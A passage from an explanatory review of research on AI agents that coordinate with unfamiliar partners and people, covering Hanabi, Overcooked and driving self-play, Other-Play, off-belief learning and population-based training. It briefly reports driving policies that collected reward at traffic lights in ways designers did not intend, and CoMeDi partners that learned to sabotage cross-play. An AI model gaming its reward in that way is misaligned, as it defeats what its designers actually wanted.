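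Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) asked how useful a small dataset can be. For their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, they collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a site whose players use a published family of conventions. They trained clones on all these games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. The penalty allowed the clones to keep the conventions while self-play fixed their worst weakness. In three-player games, the original clones lost all their lives and scored zero about 71 per cent of the time, while the improved versions almost never did.

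These improved clones are the challenge's human proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues keep them on a server, and entrants register in advance for a single run of 1,000 games. Entrants may train on only 3,079 released games. The initial average scores with the proxies were:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
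| Best response to a clone | Released set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Released set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

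Off-belief learning and Other-Play are training methods meant to prevent arbitrary conventions, and Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many self-play partners. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, played only 100 games per setting.

In the top row, a method that had never seen a human game beat every method trained on the released set, which is evidence against the view that human data are indispensable. The last row supports that view, since the same recipe that scored 19.41 with the small set scored 22.59 with all the games. But that comparison favors the larger dataset, because the test partners began as clones of the play in those same games. Dizdarević and colleagues also had not yet tested the proxies with real people.

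### Driving as a test

Driving is a good test of the view, because it has both arbitrary conventions and a long record of human behaviour. Researchers have also tried it with and without that record. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) first trained a clone on 200 nine-second traffic scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained an agent by self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone:

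training loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × *D*

*D* = Σ clone(*a*) × log [clone(*a*) / agent(*a*)]

Here clone(*a*) and agent(*a*) are the probabilities that each gives to action *a*. Suppose that the clone keeps right with probability 0.9 and left with 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the agent's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, *D* is 0.04. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, so that the agent mostly keeps left, *D* is 1.76. Both sides of the road earn the same reward, so even a small λ decides between them, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky used 0.06. Where copying people would lower the reward, the reward can outweigh the penalty. When the recorded actions were replayed in the simulator, cars left the road more than 12 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the trained agents.

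One test of coordination put the agent among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. In new scenes, it collided 14.65 per cent of the time, against 27.3 per cent for an agent trained by plain self-play. When each agent drove among copies of itself, the rates were closer, at 6.4 and 8.94 per cent respectively. In the replay test, the clone alone collided about as often as the first agent, but reached its goal less than half the time.

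*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, generated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. The policy beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers, and the paper reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

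The two studies don't contradict each other as directly as their conclusions suggest. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured how much records of human driving improve a fairly weak agent rewarded only for reaching its goal. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured how well a policy can drive after far more practice. Their agents also had help from people, through the design of their rewards. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms and randomised training conditions to produce natural and cautious driving.

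Designers can use those terms to build in their knowledge of traffic. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the Gigaflow approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* but fell short of its results. Their policies had no incentive to stop at stop signs, which have no meaning for an agent unless its reward or data provide one. At traffic lights, the policies collected reward in ways the designers had not intended.

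Cornelisse and colleagues compared training with and without human data at a larger scale, using 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. These are the results among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes:

| Training | Human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
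| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. It also more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of journeys that ended safely at the goal hardly changed (96.7 per cent without the data and 96.8 per cent with it). The stronger argument for the data is that the remaining collisions were less severe. Without human data, 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely. For the human-regularised agent, the figure was 2.0 per cent.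 That agent kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions, while the agent without human data rushed to its goal and swerved round whoever was in the way.

Plain self-play had gone from colliding in 27.3 per cent of scenes in 2024 to 2.7 per cent. The tests differ in several ways, including which car the agent controls, but much of the earlier failure probably came from too little practice. Human data still helped after this improvement. The comparison does not show whether half an hour of that data works better than Gigaflow's nine reward terms, because the plain self-play agent had neither.

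The replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, so they can't brake for it or be startled into a mistake, as a person might. Both studies copied only the path of the autonomous vehicle that carried the recording equipment, because its data were cleaner, so the training record isn't purely a sample of ordinary drivers.

Researchers still disagree about the penalty itself. *SPACeR* (2025) treats divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to putting self-play policies on the road, and uses a large model of human driving to keep agents close to human behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that tying an agent to recorded behaviour stops it from exploring freely beyond it. This objection has some merit for an agent that could drive better than people, but a manoeuvre that is better in isolation may be worse when other drivers don't expect it.

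### Cost, privacy and narrow samples

Human data are expensive compared with simulated practice. Hu, Wu and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs a lot of data. Testing with people is more expensive still. They paid participants with gift cards worth $40 or $80 and paid experts for the time they spent waiting and playing, but still could not collect enough games to distinguish their two agents' performance clearly. The driving results show that a little human data can be enough for some tasks. Hanabi is harder, and agents that learned from 1,858 two-player games did worse than a method that used no human data. This may be because a driving agent can learn most of its skill in simulation and needs human data mainly to choose among a few broad habits, while a Hanabi player has to learn a vocabulary of hints.

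Privacy is a more serious problem for a home robot than for a card game, because a recording of someone's kitchen can reveal when they eat, who visits and whether they are ill. A robot could learn a household's habits on its own hardware and send nothing back. If half an hour of recording is enough, a firm can also ask volunteers for it instead of recording every customer, but people who volunteer may not behave like those who refuse.

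Each of these datasets leaves out some players. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, so their clones learned little from the least capable players, who might need a robot's help most. Two-player games in the released Hanabi set average 23.37 points and never fall below 13, while the games that Hu, Wu and colleagues used average 15.88. An agent trained on the released set has learned from much stronger players than most of those it would meet on the platform where the other games were played.

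One response is to simulate more kinds of people, as Hu, Wu and colleagues did when they generated partners of different skill levels from a single dataset. Another is to do without new recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents NOMAD, which adapts a driving policy to an unfamiliar city by running self-play on that city's map. An agent can learn the local lanes and junctions from a map, but someone still has to watch local drivers to find out whether they let others merge.

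## Avoiding conventions a stranger could not guess

An agent should not rely on a habit if a different one would have served it equally well, because a stranger cannot guess which one it has. An agent can learn driving conventions by watching local drivers, but some situations have no examples to learn from. For instance, nobody has recorded how delivery robots from rival firms should share a pavement, and human habits may not determine which robot gives way. The firms could agree in advance to train their robots with a method that never settles on an arbitrary option.

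This view is most persuasive when the partner is another machine. Firms that tried to agree on conventions would need one for every situation their products might meet, including unforeseen ones. They would need to agree on a training method only once, and would not have to share their agents or collect human data. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, accept that copying people is promising where there is enough data, but object that it does not help researchers understand the principles that let people coordinate. An agent that followed those principles could handle a task that no person has done.

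### The lever that pays less

Hu and colleagues make the case with a small game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are identical, so the players can only choose at random, and they average 0.1 points.

Now suppose that one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Two players who choose at random among the other nine levers match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one they can both single out, so if both notice this, they pull it and score 0.9 every time. Self-play agents never learn this strategy, because an agent that practises with a copy of itself can settle on any of the other nine levers and score the full point. In 30 training runs, self-play agents scored 1 point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with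 agents from other runs.

The 0.9 lever is a good choice even if the stranger probably doesn't reason this way. Suppose the stranger pulls it with probability *q* and is otherwise equally likely to pull any of the other nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*q* on average, and pulling one of the others earns (1 − *q*) / 9, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever *q* is above about 0.11. However, it earns nothing with a partner who is certain to go for the full point. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained as a best response to a mixture of self-play agents would choose at random among the other nine levers, and would be right to do so with those partners.

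### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, searches for the equivalent of the 0.9 lever in larger games. It relies on a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game's situations, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If a robot has to reach the centre of an empty square room, reflecting the room and exchanging "left" with "right" is also a symmetry.

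Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' policies and *J*(π₁, π₂) their average score. Self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

the average, over all symmetries φ, of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If both players always pull lever 3, they score 1 in self-play. After a random relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so the pair averages 0.11. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so two players who pull it still score 0.9.

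The argument that Other-Play is the best rule for designers to share has two steps. First, relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score, so relabelling only the partner gives the same average score as relabelling each player independently. Second, independent relabelling is a fair description of two designers who share a training method but no labels, since neither can tell which of the other's levers is "lever 3". Other-Play therefore maximises the average score with strangers over all the policies a shared method could produce. A designer whose counterpart uses Other-Play also has nothing to gain by using something else.

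The method is easy to add to existing training software. At the start of each practice game, the software randomly relabels the game for each agent, which then sees and acts in its own version. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours, so that one agent might see a card as red while its partner saw it as blue. A private code such as "red means play your newest card" then fails during training, and the agents drop it. They did not shuffle the ranks, which are not interchangeable because the stacks have to run from 1 to 5.

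### Hanabi with strangers and with people

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with one another. Other-Play raised the average with one another to 15.32, with almost no loss in the score with training partners. Self-play agents that also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable did slightly better, averaging 17.65 with one another, although this task has nothing to do with symmetry. It apparently pushed them to act on information they could be sure of. Combining Other-Play with the prediction task raised the average to 22.07.

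Shuffling colours doesn't remove every private convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling doesn't affect this rule because it treats all colours alike, but a stranger would have no reason to guess it.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent that combined both changes and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The averages include the points scored in those games, which the usual rules would reduce to zero. Two different people played each deck,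 one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004).

This is evidence that avoiding arbitrary conventions helps an agent coordinate with people, though it comes from only 40 games. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from shuffling colours, because the self-play agent was a ready-made model from an earlier project. That agent had also averaged 20.99 points with agents trained from other random seeds, so its success with them did not carry over to the players from the board game club.

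People also don't necessarily prefer agents that score higher. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that Other-Play had the best documented average score with human players at the time, but that people still considered rule-based agents better teammates. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hanabi experiment with 241 people in which even the team's score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent.

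### Off-belief learning

The fifth-card code survives Other-Play because the partner has learned to infer more from a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first training agents to play without inferring anything from a partner's choices, then adding such inferences one layer at a time.

The training goes as follows:

1. Start with a policy that acts completely at random. Train a model to estimate the hidden cards on the assumption that this policy made every move so far. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its reasons, but if it points out a green card, the card is still green.
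2. Train a new policy, level 1. At each turn, draw a possible set of hidden cards from the model, try an action, and let the partner reply with level 1 as it currently stands. Reinforce the actions that score well.
3. For level 2, repeat both steps, but assume that level 1 made the past moves. Level 3 interprets past moves as level 2's, and so on.

A level 1 agent treats its partner's past moves as random but expects the partner to play competently from then on. It takes hints literally, but it still gives useful ones because it expects the partner to act sensibly on the literal information. Unlike a level 1 agent, a level 2 agent infers that a partner who passes up a move that looks good can see a reason against it.

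Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should reach the same policy. At the last move of the game, the agent's beliefs about the hidden cards depend only on the level below, which is already fixed. Those beliefs determine the value of each action, and the values determine the policy. The values at the move before are then determined too, and so on back to the start. In self-play, beliefs depend on the partner's policy and the policy depends on beliefs, so many different combinations of the two can be consistent.

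The proof requires players to move one at a time. Designers can put simultaneous moves in order and hide the first player's move from the second, but different orders may produce different policies, so the designers would also have to agree on the order.

### Cat and Dog

A small game shows what level 1 does. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob cannot see it. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without changing the score, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob can guess the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or he can give up and gain 0.5.

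If both players use the same code for the light, they score +10 every time. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and players who use different codes score −10. When agents trained by self-play in separate runs are paired, about half the pairs score +10 and the rest score −10, for an average near zero.

At level 1, Bob treats the light as random, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he gives up for 0.5. If he sees the pet, he names it. The value of each of Alice's actions therefore depends on the kind of Bob she expects:

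| Alice's action | Bob shares her code | Level 1 Bob | Random Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the light | 10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 | −4.83 |

An Alice trained with off-belief learning removes the barrier, and the pair gets 5 whichever training run each comes from. Other-Play gives the same answer here because swapping cat and dog is a symmetry of the game. Bob only has to recognise the animal he sees. Machines do not find this solution automatically. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent language models take the risk of signalling with the light instead.

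### K-level reasoning and the Hanabi scores

The last column of the table shows k-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics. A level 1 player makes the best response to a random player, a level 2 player to a level 1 player, and so on. The random player acts randomly in the future as well as in the past, so a level 1 Alice has no reason to sacrifice points to show Bob the pet, and she ends the game. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with a closely related method, players at higher levels switched directly from ending the game to using the light as an arbitrary code.

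Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi in 2020, but agents from separate runs never averaged more than 2.5 points together. Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at once instead of one at a time. When they trained one level at a time, each level learned the quirks of the finished agent below it. Level 5 agents lost all their lives in 0.4 per cent of games with the level 4 agent they had trained with, but in about 20 per cent of games with level 4 agents from other runs. Training all the levels at once cut the rate with agents from other runs to 0.6 per cent. A partner that is still changing is less predictable, so its moves reveal less about its cards, and the level above has to rely more on the literal content of hints. Cui and colleagues also trained a final agent as a best response to all the levels together.

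Both groups tested their agents with Clone Bot, a behaviour-cloned human proxy built from games on an online platform. These are their average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| Method | With itself | With other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
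| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level, with final best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Level 1 of off-belief learning scored almost 21 out of 25 in Hanabi without using conventions. It did worse than Other-Play when paired with agents from other training runs, but much better when paired with Clone Bot, a human proxy. Taking hints literally helped it play with Clone Bot, and cross-play scores would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order. The result fits the later challenge run by Dizdarević and colleagues, in which off-belief learning again did far better than Other-Play with human proxies.

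The higher levels are less neutral than their derivation suggests. Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with one bot that signals mainly by rank and another that signals mainly by colour. Between levels 2 and 4, the average score rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with the colour bot but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with the rank bot. Each added layer of inference appears to have made the agents better suited to partners who signal by colour and worse suited to those who signal by rank, although nobody chose to favour colour.

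### Ties that the rule leaves open

Other-Play's proof has a gap because it assumes that only one policy scores highest after relabelling. Treutlein and colleagues show that several policies can tie for the highest score, and that these may not work together.

An example from Treutlein and colleagues has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Neither lever stands out, so both players start at random. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. Both plans average 0.5 over the two rounds, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always pull different levers in the second round after matching in the first, and their average is −0.5. In Treutlein and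 colleagues' experiments, some training runs learned one plan and some learned the other.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a fixed formula that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. They proved that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it, and in their tests it came close to the best possible score. But the formula was a neural network with random settings, so the designers had in effect agreed on an arbitrary convention, though a more general one. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem had been posed wrongly, so they proposed that designers share only high-level ideas.

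Most people would repeat the lever that had just worked. A preference for simple plans would lead to the same choice, and designers could plausibly share that preference without arranging it. But nobody has a precise account of which preferences count as natural, and Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is vague. The problem may also be limited in practice. Other-Play was the method that Wolski and colleagues found to work about as well across implementations as within one.

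### Randomness instead of a list of symmetries

Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries beforehand. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but finding all the symmetries of an unfamiliar game is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* proposes a method that learns them from experience, but it finds only approximate symmetries and may miss some.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting a standard training setting can often achieve the same result. Many learning methods give agents a small bonus for acting randomly, to keep them exploring. The bonus is a coefficient, α, times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the available actions. Forkel and colleagues raised α well above its usual value and,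 after training, had each agent always take its most probable action.

The paper illustrates this with a game similar to the example of robots that can swerve or slow down. Two players each get 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, both get 1. With a small bonus, each training run settles on the first or second action by chance, so players from separate runs average 0 when paired. With a large bonus, the partner stays close to random during training. Against a completely random partner, the first and second actions each average only a third of a point, while the third still earns 1. Once the size of the bonus, α, was above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, players in every run favoured the third action.

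Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries without anyone having to list them. The proof covers an idealised learner that follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. In an earlier version of the paper, Forkel and colleagues extended the result to the noisy steps of real training, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer the extension as a conjecture.

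In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average score when agents from separate runs played together from 15.45 to 24.45, above the 24.30 that the best specialised methods had reached. In four-player games, the score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. One two-player run takes a little over 40 hours of computing, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning.

The bonus fails when the best plan depends on a partner who makes almost no mistakes. In Forkel and colleagues' version of Cat and Dog, which has slightly different payoffs, Alice gets 1 point for ending the game and loses 3 or 8 points for removing the barrier. Removing it is better than ending the game if Bob then guesses right more than 70 per cent of the time when the loss is 3, or more than 95 per cent when it is 8. A bonus large enough to stop the players inventing a code for the light also makes Bob too erratic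 to reach 95 per cent, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point, although removing the barrier would have brought 2 with a correct guess. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn to play.

### When the partner is a person

Agents trained with high entropy scored nearly perfectly when paired with agents from separate runs, but such agents did very badly in Chirra and colleagues' test with a bot that follows human players' conventions. In theory, these methods make agents compatible with partners who follow the same rule, but people have not agreed to follow it.

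Other programs may not share an agent's conventions either. Siu and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with partners trained by the same method and with a pool of assorted programs. A level 4 off-belief agent scored higher than an Other-Play agent with partners trained by the same method (23.93 to 23.00), but lower with the pool (13.54 to 16.40). The pool included several close relatives of the Other-Play agent, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better, but it does show that the ranking can depend heavily on the choice of partners.

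Exact symmetries are also rarer outside games. A real corridor may be slightly wider on one side, and a real kitchen may have a window on only one wall. Such details technically remove the symmetry, and with it Other-Play's protection, even if nobody would think to coordinate using them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes that agents coordinate on what they are both attending to, a signal that remains useful when a game has no symmetries.

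The most serious objection is that people do use labels. If someone painted one of ten equal levers red, two people would probably both pull it. A method that must ignore labels would still choose at random and score 0.1 on average. Hayler and colleagues note that traditional methods cannot use this kind of meaning and instead choose a safe option with a lower reward. Designers could tell an agent that red stands out, but this approach was meant to work without such knowledge about people.

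People also build conventions as they go. After stepping left twice in the corridor, a person expects to be met on that side again. A level 1 off-belief agent treats those two steps as random and learns nothing from them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture this ability, or the way human Hanabi players discard cards to be as predictable as possible. Hayler and colleagues consider it better to miss such opportunities than to gamble on a convention the partner may not share. That is reasonable when the partner can easily adjust to the cautious option, as in Cat and Dog. Adjusting may be harder on a road, because a car that slows down in every uncertain situation can surprise the driver behind.

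## Training with many partners and in many environments

An agent that has practised with some partners who keep left and others who keep right does not need to avoid conventions about sides, because it can see which side the other person takes and use the free one. Many researchers therefore train agents with a population of simulated partners that behave in different ways. They argue that if the population is varied enough, a real person will behave similarly to partners the agent has already trained with.

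This approach doesn't require designers to record people in their homes, write a library of partner types by hand or persuade other designers to use the same training method. The population also doesn't need a copy of every person, because different people can call for the same response. If two cooks differ in speed, route and experience but both load the pot and ignore the dishes, the agent should fetch the dishes for both. A kitchen has far fewer useful responses than there are people, so a modest population might be enough to teach the agent all of those responses. Engineers reason similarly when they train robots in simulators that vary friction and lighting at random, so that the real world is one more variation.

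Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) turn this idea into a measure in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. A population's coverage is the highest score each possible partner would get with any member of the population, averaged over everyone the agent might meet. Nobody can calculate that average without access to those people, but it helps in deciding what kind of variety to look for.

### Fictitious Co-Play

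Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced the best-known version of this approach, Fictitious Co-Play. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Each run makes its own arbitrary choices, such as which way to walk round a counter.
2. Save copies of each agent during training and keep three: the untrained network, a copy that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent. This produces 96 partners of varying skill at no extra training cost.
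3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning. Then train a new agent, drawing one of them at random for each game. The partners cannot adjust to the agent, so the agent has to adjust to them. Its network has a memory, which lets it change its behaviour as it sees what a partner does.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kinds of variety mattered by changing the training population. These are the average numbers of soups delivered in games of 540 timesteps, across the five standard kitchens:

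| Training partners | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages of training | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent trained only with the 32 finished partners could have met up to 32 sets of conventions, but it delivered fewer than half as many soups with the human proxy as the full version, which also trained with weaker partners. Much of the benefit therefore came from the weaker partners, perhaps because they lead the agent into situations that skilled partners never create. Similarly, Gessler and colleagues concluded that agents in the original Overcooked fail largely because they meet unfamiliar situations. People also resemble the weaker partners in that they spend much of the game standing still.

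Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents, and after every two games said which of the last two partners they preferred. Participants earned 10 cents per soup, so the average bonus of $6.74 works out to a little over three soups per game. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned partner (p < 0.001 for each).

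People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, although its advantage over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got stuck less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as the human players did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

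The study does not show that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen, fewer than half as many as Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of that data for the training clone. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found in tests with people that human data was a better source of training partners than simulated populations, especially in a more complex kitchen.

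### Making the partners different

Separate self-play runs can produce agents with the same habits. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained populations of four self-play agents on a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. The agents in each population favoured 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one population all four favoured the same landmark. Four random choices would cover 2.7 landmarks on average, so chance alone could explain this result, and more runs would soon cover the rest. But more runs help much less if training nearly always leads to the same habits.

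Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, MEP, trains the partners side by side and adds a small bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy. Suppose two partners can each go for an onion or a dish. If both always choose the onion, the average policy has zero entropy. If one always chooses the onion and the other the dish, the average policy is half and half, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

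The entropy is also 1 bit if both partners toss a coin, so the bonus rewards random behaviour as well as disagreement between partners. Only the disagreement gives the agent distinct habits to learn. MEP also makes the agent practise most with the partners it finds hardest. With a population of four and the settings Teiletche and colleagues used, the hardest partner appears in 40 per cent of games and the easiest in 10 per cent.

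MEP's partners still all pursue the official score, but people may have other preferences. A cook might enjoy loading pots and avoid handling dishes, even when the team needs dishes. Strouse and colleagues warn that their own method may produce poor partners for people who approach a task in ways its reward function does not reflect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which gives simulated partners their own preferences. The agent cannot see these preferences and has to adapt to them. Sarkar and colleagues object that methods of this kind require a designer to specify the possible rewards, which may be impractical in a complex environment.

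### CoMeDi and the problem of sabotage

Partners can act differently without following different conventions. Two cooks who divide the work in the same way but take different routes across the kitchen will choose different actions at many steps, yet either could replace the other and the team would deliver as many soups. Sarkar and colleagues therefore measure difference by cross-play, the score two partners get when paired with each other. A new partner that already scores well with a member of the population adds little. If two partners each score well with a copy of themselves but badly together, they follow different conventions.

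Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners to the population one at a time. Each new partner π is trained to maximise

*J*(π, π) − α × *J*(π, ρ) + β × *M*(π, ρ)

Here *J*(π, π) is the new partner's self-play score, ρ is the existing partner with whom it scores highest, and *J*(π, ρ) is their cross-play score. *M* is a safeguard against sabotage, and α and β set the weights. As an invented example, ignore *M* and suppose that α is 0.5. A candidate that scores 200 with a copy of itself and 190 with ρ is worth 200 − 95 = 105. A candidate that scores 180 with a copy and 40 with ρ is worth 180 − 20 = 160, so training favours it even though its self-play score is slightly lower.

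Without the safeguard, training can find an easier way to lower the cross-play score. For example, a cook can start each game by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of that cook picks up the plate, and the two then work normally. If a partner leaves the plate there, the cook stops cooperating. The cook therefore scores very poorly with other partners, even though it may divide the work exactly as they do.

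CoMeDi prevents this by adding practice games that begin with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switch to self-play without warning. *M* is the score after the switch. A cook that stops cooperating when it sees an unfamiliar move now lowers its own score. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game in which two players try to land on the same spot on a beam. A player stepped off the beam, which ends the game with a large penalty, in 16 per cent of cross-play games without the safeguard and in none with it. When the safeguard had the highest weight, however, the new partner followed the same path as the existing one in 24 per cent of games, so too strong a safeguard reduces the variety that CoMeDi is meant to create.

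Sarkar and colleagues tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the kitchen in which cooks can easily block each other:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi agent | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| CoMeDi agent without the safeguard | 2.48 |
| Agent trained with partners that differ in their actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

The CoMeDi agent's advantage over the other agents was clear (p < 0.001), while its advantage over an expert human was only just significant (p = 0.045). The most informative comparison is between the agents trained with and without the safeguard, because they differ in little else. It suggests that practising with saboteurs prepares an agent poorly for working with people, who rarely sabotage their partners.

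### Sampling partners from a model

Even a varied population is a finite set of partners, and a person's style may fall between two of them. Liang and colleagues argue that using a set of separate agents soon becomes impractical as tasks grow more complex. Their method, GAMMA, instead trains a generative model to produce partners. The model's encoder compresses a recorded game into a short set of numbers that represents a player's style. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Changing the numbers produces a new partner, which may blend styles that appeared separately in the recordings. The agent practises with a new partner in each game.

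The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. A designer who has only a few human games can encode them, average the resulting numbers and draw practice partners from around that average. This concentrates training on human-like styles, while the larger supply of simulated games teaches the model how to play. Liang and colleagues report that GAMMA improved results with real people whichever source they used, including when its model learned from the same simulated agents that the competing method used directly.

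With random sampling, the agent often practices with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, instead search a generative model of partners for those with whom the agent does badly. Their method, GOAT, keeps the model fixed during the search, so it can choose only among styles that the model learned from cooperative play. Without this limit, the search could produce partners that refuse to cooperate. Chaudhary and colleagues report that GOAT outperformed earlier methods with people in Overcooked.

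### When every training partner leaves the same job undone

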